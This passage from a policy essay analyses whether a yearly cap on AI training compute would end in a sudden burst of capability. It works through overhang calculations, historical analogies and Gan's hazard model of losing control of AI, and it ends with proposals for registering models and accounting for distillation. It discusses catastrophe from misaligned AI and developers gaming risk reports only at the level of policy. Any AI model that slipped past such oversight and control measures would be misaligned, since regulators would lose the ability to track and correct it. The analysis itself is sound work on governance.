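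The capped developer's lack of experience might also have a lasting effect. Its largest run under the cap would have used about 10^28 FLOP, and its next would be 24.5 times as large. An uncapped developer would have worked up through the sizes in between and learned from the failures at each. It might also have had better models to help with its research. But the capped developer would have had more spare chips for experiments, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

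### Why the stores do not multiply

Now suppose the developer has released nothing since year 2. Its withheld year-5 model has 110 times the effective compute of its latest public one. Multiplying the factors from all three stores gives 110 × 24.5 × 9, or about 24,000.

That figure counts some of the recipe gains twice. A factor of 27 within the 110 comes from three years of better recipes, which the developer has already used to train the withheld model. If that model uses the year-5 recipe, no older gains are left to store, so the factor of 9 no longer applies.

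The remaining product, about 2,700, is the full distance from the public year-2 model to the new run. The new run could cover that distance even if the developer deleted the withheld model on the day the cap ended. Continuing to train the withheld model would save at most 4% of the new run's compute. It could be more useful as a teacher, though a student trained with 24.5 times as much compute might have little to learn from it.

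The withheld model does change the timing. The developer could release it at once and raise the level available to the public by a factor of 110, then release the new model a year or more later and raise it by a further factor of 24.5. If rivals had been releasing good models all along, the first increase would be much smaller.

The gains from different recipes do not always multiply either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without a series of historical innovations. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced, but they measured a gain of 7.9 times.

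A developer that estimated its backlog of recipes from separate small experiments could make the same mistake. If its improvements overlapped to the same degree, a predicted factor of 9 would really be about 4.4, and the burst would be about 107-fold. The example's threefold yearly gain comes from comparing whole models over time, so it should already account for most of this overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the advantage of transformers grew with training compute. They attribute 88% of the historical efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude, to the transformer and a better balance between parameters and training data, both of which help more as compute grows. Their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation.

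If future recipes behave the same way, bigger runs will bring out most of their value. In the extreme case, a fivefold increase in training compute brings a threefold gain in recipe efficiency, and recipes do not improve otherwise. Under the cap, recipes would then improve only 1.4-fold a year, and effective compute would grow 2.2-fold. A run 24.5 times as large would bring a recipe gain of about 9 all at once. The burst would again be about 220-fold, but it would now equal almost seven years of growth under the cap. The cap would slow progress much more while it lasted, and lifting it would undo much more of the slowdown.

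### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the example as it was.

| Change | Gain in training compute | Gain from unused recipes | Gain in effective compute | Years of growth under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5× | 9× | 220× | 3.4 |
| No unused recipes | 24.5× | 1× | 24.5× | 2.0 |
| Recipes improve 6-fold a year | 24.5× | 36× | 880× | 3.0 |
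| Recipes improve 2.2-fold a year | 24.5× | 4.9× | 120× | 3.8 |
| Chip stock grows 2.0-fold a year | 12× | 9× | 110× | 3.0 |
| Chip stock grows 2.6-fold a year | 45× | 9× | 410× | 3.8 |
| A quarter of the chips cannot be moved | 18× | 9× | 170× | 3.3 |
| The run can use only 40% of the chips | 12× | 9× | 110× | 3.0 |
| The allowance starts at 5% of capacity | 98× | 9× | 880× | 4.3 |
| The cap ends after year 2 | 8.3× | 9× | 74× | 2.7 |

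The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to give 179 models a score on a single capability scale. For models that share a recipe, they fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with one recipe and several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each year a developer needed about a sixth as much compute to reach the same score.

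The three Llama families gave quite different values of k, so the estimates of recipe progress range from 1-fold a year, which means no improvement, to 50-fold a year. With no improvement, the burst would be only 24.5-fold, but it would equal 6.8 years of growth under the cap, because only the compute allowance would be growing. At 50-fold a year, two years of unused recipes would make the burst about 61,000-fold, but that would equal just 2.5 years of growth, because such fast recipe progress would also weaken the cap by speeding up growth under it.

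The 2.2-fold row uses the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where recipes improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. If the model uses an estimate for OpenAI cited in the paper, recipe efficiency grows at about 95% of the rate of experimental compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If experimental compute grew 2.3-fold a year along with the chips, recipes would improve about 2.2-fold a year.

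The share of its chips that a developer can use in one training run is easier to check against real fleets. If cloud companies control a quarter of the developer's fleet and the developer trains on 80% of the rest, the run uses 60% of the fleet.

Distance and hardware differences could reduce the share further. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put Anthropic's compute at the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. The largest site that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, or roughly 40% of the total. That campus used Amazon's Trainium chips, while much of the rest of Anthropic's compute came from Nvidia and Google chips. Training one model across all three kinds of chip would be much harder than training it on one campus.

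However, a developer that outbid its rivals to rent enough chips to double its fleet would double the jump in training compute.

Changing several assumptions together gives a much wider range. If chips grow 2.0-fold a year and the developer trains on half of them for three months with no unused recipes, the burst is only about twofold. If chips grow 2.6-fold a year, recipes improve sixfold and the allowance starts at 5% of capacity, a year-long run gives a burst of about 6,500-fold. Both combinations seem less likely than the middle of the table, but the result depends more on the developer's circumstances than on the cap's growth rate.

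### How long conversion takes

The figure of 24.5 assumes a run that lasts a whole year. A developer in a hurry would get less:

| Length of run on 80% of the chips | Gain in training compute | Gain in effective compute with two years of unused recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0× | 18× |
| 3 months | 6.1× | 55× |
| 6 months | 12× | 110× |
| 12 months | 24.5× | 220× |

Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI projects that they would last a full year by around 2029 if this continued, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. But it also cites its earlier calculation that no run should last more than six months when hardware and recipes are improving rapidly. A developer that starts later can use more chips and a better recipe, and may finish with a better model on the same date.

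The best length in the example follows from a short calculation. A run of L years that must end on a fixed date starts L years earlier, with fewer chips and an older recipe. If chips and recipes together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. With chips growing 2.3-fold and recipes threefold a year, g is ln(2.3) + ln(3), or about 1.93. The best run therefore lasts about 0.52 years, or just over six months. If the developer could add new chips to the run as they arrived, starting early would cost it only an older recipe, and the best length would rise to about eight months.

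Moving the chips need not take long. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to keep its image generator running when it became very popular in March 2025. OpenAI was moving chips from research to inference, whereas a burst would require moving them from inference to training, which needs faster connections. Still, the episode shows that a large developer can reassign chips when it urgently needs to.

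A very large run would also need software that nobody had used at that size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data within and between chips begins to limit training beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and that unavoidable communication delays set a harder limit at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The year-long run in the example would use 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP, well past the first limit but far below the second. The year-5 allowance is only half the first limit, so the developer would first face this problem in the run after the cap.

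Processing much more data in each training step might solve the problem, but the developer would have to test whether that harmed the model. If data movement cut the chips' utilization from 40% to 20%, it would halve the gain from a run of any given length.

CoreWeave's experience with new hardware suggests that preparation could take from a few weeks to about three months. If the pre-training run then took three to twelve months, it would finish roughly four to fifteen months after the cap ended. Post-training and safety tests would follow. Anthropic had Mythos for about four months before releasing it generally, so the public might wait a year or more for the new model even if the developer hurried.

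### What the extra effective compute would buy

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and a 220-fold increase does not make a model 220 times as capable. For AI systems that already match the best people in a profession, Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that each further tenfold increase in effective compute from better software could allow three times as many copies of the model, running 1.25 times as fast, with a 20-fold improvement in rank. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best would be a 20-fold improvement.

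Redwood Research prefers another version, in which each factor of ten raises the quality of the model's work by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within the profession. The number of copies and the speed rise as before. At this rate, the 220-fold burst raises quality by about 2.8 standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, that is the gap between the median member and roughly the 5,000th best.

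The two versions give different results near the top of the human range. Suppose a model is as good as the 1,000th best of those two million people. A 220-fold burst would make it about as good as the best of them in the rank version, but about as good as the best person in the combined population of a thousand Earths in the other. Redwood Research thinks the rank version may be more accurate around the level of top humans but too slow beyond it.

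The estimate of 1.2 standard deviations comes partly from comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people also take. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. It scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the law school admission test, 0.5 higher on the SAT and 1.9 higher on an advanced calculus exam. The spare chips in the example raise effective compute 24.5-fold on their own, so they could produce a gap about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Estimates based on human brain size and on AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself to play Go, are larger, at about 2 to 6 standard deviations for each factor of ten.

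Across the range of 1 to 6, the 220-fold burst is worth 2.3 to 14 standard deviations. The upper figure is far beyond human variation, and the author calls the whole analysis speculative.

A different approach uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the horizon grows with effective compute to the power of 0.45. Ho and colleagues also found a link between their capability scores and time horizons, which, combined with their average value of k, implies a power of about 0.62.

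| Measure of the burst | Spare chips alone (24.5×) | Chips and two years of recipes (220×) |
|---|---|---|
| Years of growth without a cap, at 15-fold a year | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviations, at 1.2 for each factor of ten | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Growth in time horizon, at a power of 0.45 | 4.3× | 12× |
| Growth in time horizon, at a power of 0.62 | 7.3× | 28× |

A system with a ten-hour horizon would therefore move to tasks that take a person about three working weeks at the lower power, or seven at the higher. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the spare chips alone would add about as much as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The chips and unused recipes together would add about as much as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

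These two conversions are better measured than the one in standard deviations, but they are based on a few families of older open models. Among those models, the gain in time horizon seemed to level off slightly at the largest sizes. If that continues, the burst would be worth less than the table suggests. Time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks, and a model could improve much more slowly at work that is harder to check.

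The gain from chips also differs from the software gains that Redwood Research had in mind, because a larger training run usually produces a larger model. Redwood Research says that ten times the training compute roughly triples the compute needed to run the model. A model from a run 24.5 times as large would need about five times as much, so the developer could run only a fifth as many copies on the same chips. Better recipes could reverse this, but the developer would have to use some of the gains from them to reduce the compute needed to run the model instead of making it smarter.

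## Whether the burst would happen, and whether it would be worse than steady progress

The stores could produce a burst, but an opponent of the growth cap also has to show that they probably would, and that the burst would do more harm than the slower years had prevented. The full argument has five premises:

1. Capability accumulates in storage while the cap is in force.
2. The stores keep their value until the cap ends.
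3. Developers can turn them into better models quickly.
4. The holders release them at about the same time.
5. A burst is more dangerous than the same progress spread over more time.

Most people who have written about this considered a full pause, with no larger training runs for some years and then a sudden end. Under a growth cap, developers still train a larger model every year, which weakens some of the premises and strengthens at least one.

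### The case that a pause ends in a jump

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 debate that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. People make AI systems safe by watching how they misbehave, correcting them and trying again. During a pause, safety researchers could practise only on existing models, which at the time meant GPT-4 and its rivals, while chip designers kept working. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, and so grow 16-fold in ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train far more powerful models almost immediately, and researchers would have little time to find and fix the new faults. Belrose thought that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) came from such jumps. Lifting the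 pause gradually would help, but she doubted that governments would manage it.

Matthew Barnett, in the same debate, also expected the overhang to grow with the length of the pause, but he was less sure that the pause would end. He argued that governments might keep extending it or lift it very slowly because everyone could see the jump coming. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. One of his precedents was Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which the government intended to last three months but later made part of a complete phase-out. If Barnett is right, a large overhang makes a sudden burst of progress less likely, and the main downside is a very long delay.

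Another participant objected that nobody was proposing a pause that simply ended, and that supporters wanted it to last until governments agreed on permanent rules for dangerous systems. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap does not guarantee that governments will ever agree on those rules.

The hardware improvement Belrose cites would not by itself produce an overhang under a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. If the computing that a fixed budget buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years, while the cap would let training compute grow 100-fold. The spare chips in the example rule exist because developers spend more on hardware every year, so the overhang depends on whether they would keep increasing their spending.

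Her point about practice is also somewhat weaker under the example rule. If developers gave them access, safety researchers would get a new model each year with 4.8 times the effective compute of the previous one. These models would be weaker than the ones they would have had without the cap, but researchers would not have to keep working on the same ones.

### Whether the stores would build up

A critic of the overhang argument, writing in 2023, thought a pause would reduce the investment and research that create an overhang. Developers who cannot train larger models need fewer chips, so chipmakers would spend less on new designs and factories. Investors would put less money into research and data centers, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these steps also have to happen in order. A company cannot install chips before someone has built the factory to make them, so completing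 the steps after a pause may take nearly as long as it would have without one. The critic saw that year's chip shortage as a sign that manufacturers were cautious even during a boom, and expected them to be more cautious if their largest customers stopped expanding.

Some readers disagreed, pointing out that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, that companies would keep buying chips to run existing models, and that hobbyists were finding many of the ways to run models faster. One of them calculated that a three-year pause would end with a jump of about 32,000-fold: 64-fold from better hardware, 64-fold from better algorithms and 8-fold from higher spending. The hardware factor assumes three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. Epoch AI reports that cost-effectiveness improves by 30% a year, which would make the hardware factor only about 2.2 over three years.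 The argument that demand for chips would continue has held up better, since in 2026 developers were short of chips for serving customers, even without counting training.

The critic conceded that a sharp rise would be much less surprising if it followed a policy that held back only one input while everything else continued at the same speed. A growth cap comes close to this because it limits only large training runs. The first premise is therefore more plausible for a growth cap than for a pause, although the gap that builds up is smaller.

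The second premise holds for chips for several years and for withheld models for perhaps one year, as long as rivals keep advancing. Recipes do not wear out, but some of the knowledge needed to use them is lost when staff leave. After a long ban, a field might need years to recruit staff again. A growth cap would drive away fewer people, since the work would continue and the companies would still be growing.

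### Catching up or resuming at the old rate

Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, describes two simple models of what happens when a leading developer resumes larger runs. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and the developer catches up with that curve once the restriction ends. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a developer that paused for a year stays a year behind where it would have been. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where.

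A model of GPT-4's size trained in 2018 would have been far weaker than GPT-4, because recipes that improve threefold a year become 81 times as efficient in four years. If compute alone had set the pace of progress, the 2018 model would have been nearly as good. This is a reason to doubt that AI progress would catch up after a pause that stops all research, but a much weaker one when the rule lets research on recipes continue, as the example rule does.

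The choice between the models matters a great deal for a long pause. Suppose the developer in the example had stopped all large runs after year 0, while its chips and recipes improved as fast as before. After five years, it could use 80% of its chips for a year to train a model with about 62,000 times the effective compute of its last one. If progress instead resumed at the uncapped rate of 15-fold a year, the next yearly model would have only 15 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause.

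Under the growth cap, the same two models give 24.5-fold and 15-fold, assuming no backlog of recipes. The developer has used most of its progress along the way, so the two estimates have little room to differ. The difference grows again if the cap starts far below what developers can do. If the allowance began at 5% of capacity instead of 20%, catching up would mean a 98-fold jump.

In the economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a developer that pauses capability research later makes up part of the lost time. The model covers the developer's progress from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. If the developer stops capability research for the first 12 months, its compute quadruples during the pause, and it then works faster than it otherwise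 would have. It finishes only 5.2 months late, so it recovers nearly seven of the 12 months. This result assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. If extra compute helped less, the developer would recover less time.

Stein-Perlman gives several reasons to expect less than full catch-up. Better models help with research, bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and generate useful data, so a developer with weaker models gets less of each. Developers also learn from practice, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Under a growth cap, developers still get this practice until the final 24.5-fold step.

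The speed of the burst also depends on preparation. With the delays estimated earlier, the first large run would finish roughly four to fifteen months after the cap ended. The critic of the overhang argument considered this kind of delay decisive. A burst takes time away from safety researchers only if developers work through the overhang faster than they would have made the same progress without the pause. If that progress would have taken a couple of years, the burst does serious damage only if it takes months, so four months would be fast enough but fifteen might not be.

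### Looking for the same pattern in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections, one covering 135 technologies and the other containing 21 case studies of possible sudden progress. He was looking for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back toward the trend. When he found that pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause, and whether a better input, such as a stronger engine or a faster chip, had driven the recovery. He also considered products that governments had banned and later allowed again.

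The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War began to divert industry to other work. Someone set a new record in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft. Once private buyers could get these engines, drivers raised the record very quickly for two years. The record never quite returned to its old trend, and then progress paused again.

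Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by rapid growth, but the causes were technical. One generation of optical cable, for example, needed three new developments to work together, while most earlier generations had needed one. American Prohibition seemed a more promising comparison, because the government banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. People drank less after the ban than before it, which at least does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

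Heninger concluded that overhang should not be the default expectation for AI, and that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. He suggested three reasons why examples of overhang are rare. First, restrictions are seldom lifted completely. When biologists ended their moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1975, for example, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Second, investors and skilled workers move elsewhere when a technology stops looking so promising. Third, when a restricted technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, progress in those inputs slows too.

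The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the several hundred technologies could have shown an overhang. Few had a pause imposed from outside, and fewer still had one that ended suddenly while a key input kept improving. Finding one partial case among so few suggests that these conditions are rare, but it does not show that overhangs are unlikely when the conditions hold.

The land speed record also resembles a growth cap more closely than the other cases do. Jet engines improved because air forces wanted them, regardless of what happened to racing cars. Customers would likewise keep demanding chips under a growth cap, so Heninger's third reason applies less to a cap than to a ban on AI development.

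Readers of Heninger's work proposed another case, the treaties that limited the size of the major navies between the world wars. One reader pointed out that the US Navy's tonnage then grew from about 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years, so the carriers the United States built during the war were much more useful than earlier ones would have been.

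Heninger looked up naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011 and found what looked like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. After talking to a writer on naval history, he decided the data were too poor to use, because they mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He also thought the size of a navy mostly reflects the international situation. Another reader made the same point about the carriers: the United States built so many because it was at war, and without the war it would not have had more than 30 large ones in 1945, even without a treaty.

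That seems the better explanation of the American figures, but it is not entirely reassuring, because governments might end a cap on AI in response to a war or a rival's breakthrough. They would then push for maximum speed, and the emergency and the stored hardware would together cause the burst.

### Whether developers would release together

A cap that stays in place and that nobody can evade causes no burst of training, however large the overhang becomes. Stein-Perlman lists the ways a cap could end: it reaches a set expiry date, it meets a condition written into the rule, the government changes its mind, or a court strikes it down. He recommends that policymakers decide in advance what will follow a ceiling, and suggests a gradually rising ceiling instead of a temporary one. A growth cap is a rising ceiling, but Cleo Nardo's version rises more slowly than the stock of chips, so it would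 still leave an overhang if it ended early.

Competition makes it expensive to hold back a finished model. Suppose a developer has a model that rivals will take 12 months to match under the cap, and it expects the cap to end in six. If it waits until then to release the model, it loses half the time it would have had the best product on the market. Its rivals will also start much larger training runs when the cap ends, and the resulting models will soon make one trained under the cap small by comparison. An approaching end date therefore gives developers a reason to release finished models before the cap ends, which would spread out the public jump.

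A developer might have some reasons to wait. Rivals can learn from a released model, and the developer might not want to help them just before their first unrestricted training run. It might also fear that a startling release would persuade the government to extend the cap, though a company that wanted to keep the cap would have a reason to release for the same effect. These reasons to wait seem weaker than the revenue lost by waiting, at least for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic lost much of its lead while it held back Mythos, which fits that view.

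Spare chips are different because a developer cannot legally use them for a large run until the cap ends. Starting later than that would lose time, so every developer would have a reason to start on the same day, even if they never discussed it.

If developers knew when the cap would end, they could also clean their data, test the software and sign rental contracts that begin that day. They probably would not store many idle chips, because they would lose the rent those chips could earn. If an unexpected court ruling ended the cap instead, developers would be at different stages of preparation, so their first large runs might finish months apart.

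The burst would be somewhat smaller if developers all started at once. One developer can double its fleet by renting chips from others, but they can't all do this. If the largest companies moved most of their chips from serving customers to training in the same month, the shortage of capacity for customers would raise prices, and a company could earn more by moving some chips back. This effect would be weaker the more each company feared finishing second, and under a wartime government it might make no difference.

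The fourth premise is therefore weak for withheld models as long as there is competition, but strong for chips if the cap ends suddenly. In that case it is also strong for unused recipes, because developers would put their best ones into the first large training run.

### Holding a capability and advancing to the next

Even a large, simultaneous burst would not necessarily be worse than steady progress. Gan divides the danger of losing control of AI into two kinds. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances. In a mountain-climbing analogy that Gan uses, the first is the danger of each day spent high up and the second is the danger of each stretch climbed. The monthly risk is

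(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × the share of danger that safety research has not removed.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the total risk, because the developer makes the same advances and faces the same step hazard but spends more months with each dangerous model. In one of Gan's calculations, a constant limit on research lengthens the 18-month period to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

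A pause at the start has the opposite effect, because the developer partly catches up. Gan adds up the monthly risks into a total H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If safety does not improve, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to H, since the first model is not very dangerous. The faster progress afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the developer spends less time with more dangerous models. Together, these changes lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the developer is waiting with a much more dangerous model.

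The rebound makes the early pause safer in this calculation, which is the reverse of the overhang argument. But the result depends on step hazard being exactly proportional to speed, so that a developer faces the same step hazard whether an advance takes a month or a year. Citing work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, Gan notes that if the danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up quickly could add risk. This is the precise version of the overhang worry, and it is worth taking seriously because testers need a certain amount of time to find faults, whatever the size of the step, and the rest of society needs time to respond.

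The example developer shows how much the assumption matters. If its cap ends after year 5 and it has used every recipe promptly, its effective compute grows by 3.4 orders of magnitude over the five years and by another 1.4 in the sixth. A developer with the same chips and no cap could have reached the same point on the same date. Suppose the uncapped developer got there at a steady 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, and that the step hazard of each advance is proportional to how fast the developer makes it, so an advance made twice as fast is twice as dangerous.

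| Path over six years | Total step hazard if speed makes no difference | Total step hazard if faster advances are proportionally more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Growth cap, then a burst | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Growth cap with two years of unused recipes, then a burst | 1.00 | 1.75 |

If developers use recipes promptly, the burst adds about 11% to the step hazard. The slower years before it offset most of the extra danger. This estimate treats every order of magnitude as equally risky, which probably understates the danger of the burst. If nearly all the danger lay in the last 1.4 orders of magnitude, the increase would be close to 74%. The first large run might also deliver the whole advance in a single model, with no weaker models for researchers to study first.

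State hazard favors the cap, since the capped developer holds less capable models for most of the six years. Nobody has measured either kind of hazard, so we can't tell from this comparison which path is safer. The comparison does show that a backlog of recipes is a bigger problem than spare chips alone, and that a burst near the most dangerous capability levels could add more risk than several years of caution at lower levels had avoided.

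### Early delays and late delays

The two hazards also help show when a slowdown is most valuable. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, because capability rises steeply at the end. A month of safety research at the start protects against all of that later danger, and waiting with the first model does little harm. If the developer pauses for a year at the start and moves its research compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. By about month 16, waiting another month does more harm than good unless the developer gives safety research much more compute than usual.

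These figures, including the 75%, rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The effect of a month of safety research is also fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, since nobody has measured it. The ranking of start dates is more reliable than the probabilities, because it doesn't change when the overall level of danger is scaled up or down.

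The best time to begin the pause changes if early safety research is less useful than later research. In one case Gan considers, the strongest models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time then moves from the start to month 9.2. The gain from waiting is modest, with the pause lowering the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

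The philosopher Nick Bostrom favors a later pause. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In many of the cases he models, the best plan is to reach human-level general AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his summary: "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and Gan reports that Bostrom considers a compute overhang one way it could backfire.

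Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. He considers people alive today, who will die of aging and disease if medical progress comes too late, so every year of delay is a serious loss to them. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the impersonal aim of reducing existential risk, which would also give weight to future generations. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would accept much longer delays.

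A growth cap suits neither view very well. It starts too loose to provide much of the early delay that Gan's main scenario favors. Its later tightening is closer to what Bostrom wants, but only if the cap is still in force when the dangerous period begins. If it lapses just before then, developers move fastest when models are most dangerous, after going slowly while models were fairly safe. A cap still in force at that point would give safety researchers extra time with powerful models, but it would also add months in which those models could cause harm.

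### Time gained and time lost

The critic of the overhang argument thought its supporters were giving a secondary effect more weight than the main one. A pause directly delays dangerous AI that would otherwise have arrived during it. The harm from a faster rebound would come later, if at all. Anyone who gives the rebound more weight therefore needs a specific reason to think its effect would be larger than that of the delay.

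In the six-year example, the capped developer reaches its year-5 level about nine months later than the steady developer with the same chips. (The delay would be about two years compared with growth of 15-fold a year, but this developer does not have the hardware to grow that fast.) The capped developer then crosses the next 1.4 orders of magnitude in one year instead of 21 months, so the burst cancels the whole nine-month delay.

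Whether that is a good trade depends on where the danger begins. If models become dangerous somewhat below the year-5 level, the cap delays them by up to nine months, which gives society time to prepare. If they become dangerous only at the end of the burst, the cap does not delay them, and researchers get less time with the models just below the dangerous level. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable in this late period, because researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. The critic agreed that this time would be valuable if most progress in safety comes near the end, but doubted that developers could use up an overhang within a few months, as they would have to for much of that time to be lost.

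The burst would be clearly worse than steady progress only if (1) the cap ended abruptly, (2) it ended shortly before models became dangerous, and (3) developers had by then built up far more hardware than they were allowed to use for training. The third condition is likely under a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The first two depend on politics and on the unknown level of capability at which models become dangerous. A government can do most about the first, by loosening the cap in steps over several years so that developers never gain the right to use the whole stockpile at once.

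## What a rule would have to limit besides training compute

Loosening the cap in steps helps only if the government controls how the cap ends. If a court struck it down or another country broke an agreement, the size of the burst would depend on the models, chips and recipes developers had already stored. To prepare for that, a government would need extra rules to keep those stores small. Inspectors can count chips, but anyone with access to a finished model can copy its files, and recipes are partly in people's heads.

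### Registering finished models and delaying their use

The least burdensome addition to the cap is a duty to register each large model when its training ends. The developer would tell a regulator how much compute it had used, which checkpoint it had started from and how the model had performed in tests. Registration would not reduce the stock of unreleased models, but the government would know how much more capable they were than released models.

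Two 2026 bills in Congress would partly address this. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary by Fist, Khan and colleagues of a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), describes both. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research.

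The end of training is a poor trigger for registration because a developer can call a model unfinished while using it internally for months. According to the Spanish-language site Diario TI, Amodei would also require a risk assessment when a company starts training a frontier model and when it starts using one internally. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that companies register any run they expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP, which is also the size of the exemption in the example rule.

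Developers would struggle to hide a large run. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret model and then lie to the government, with a good chance of being caught. Developers could more easily manipulate the test results and risk reports they filed. The newsletter writer Zvi doubts that a regulator could specify a report that would be hard for a reluctant company to game. Evaluators working inside the company could help, but Zvi says companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

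A register would also need better accounting. Under the example rule, a developer can add 9 × 10^25 FLOP to a model in ten exempt runs, and it can use an old model as a teacher without using any allowance. Aguirre's method closes both gaps. It starts from a model's output and adds up every earlier computation that could have changed that output, stopping only where a person made a significant change to the input. The results for common cases are:

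- **A fine-tuned model** carries the compute of the original model, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the fine-tuning data.
- **A distilled model** carries the compute of both the student and the teacher.
- **Trial models** that people judged and discarded do not count toward the model they kept.

Suppose the developer distills its year-3 model, which took 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP to train, into a smaller one trained with 0.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The example rule counts only the 0.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's total is at least 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP, plus the compute the larger model used to generate the training material.

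These totals work better as a ceiling on each model than as charges against a yearly allowance, because two students of the same teacher would each carry the teacher's compute. The ceiling would also have to allow for long chains of teachers. If every model learns from the previous one and uses 1.6 times as much compute, its total approaches

1 / (1 − 1/1.6) ≈ 2.7

times its own training compute. A ceiling of 2.7 times the allowance would therefore leave room for ordinary progress and still rise only 1.6-fold a year. It would not stop a developer from resuming the same model every year, though the gain from doing so is small.

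The main burden is record-keeping. Aguirre would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates and move toward cryptographic records attached to each output. Some teaching would still go unrecorded, since a developer that trains on web text may not know which parts another company's model wrote.

A waiting period would limit how a developer uses a new model in private. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei as saying that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities and let an agency extend it. Mynavi News reports that the company may still use the model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that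 internal use is safe, and that the wait gives human researchers time to study the model.

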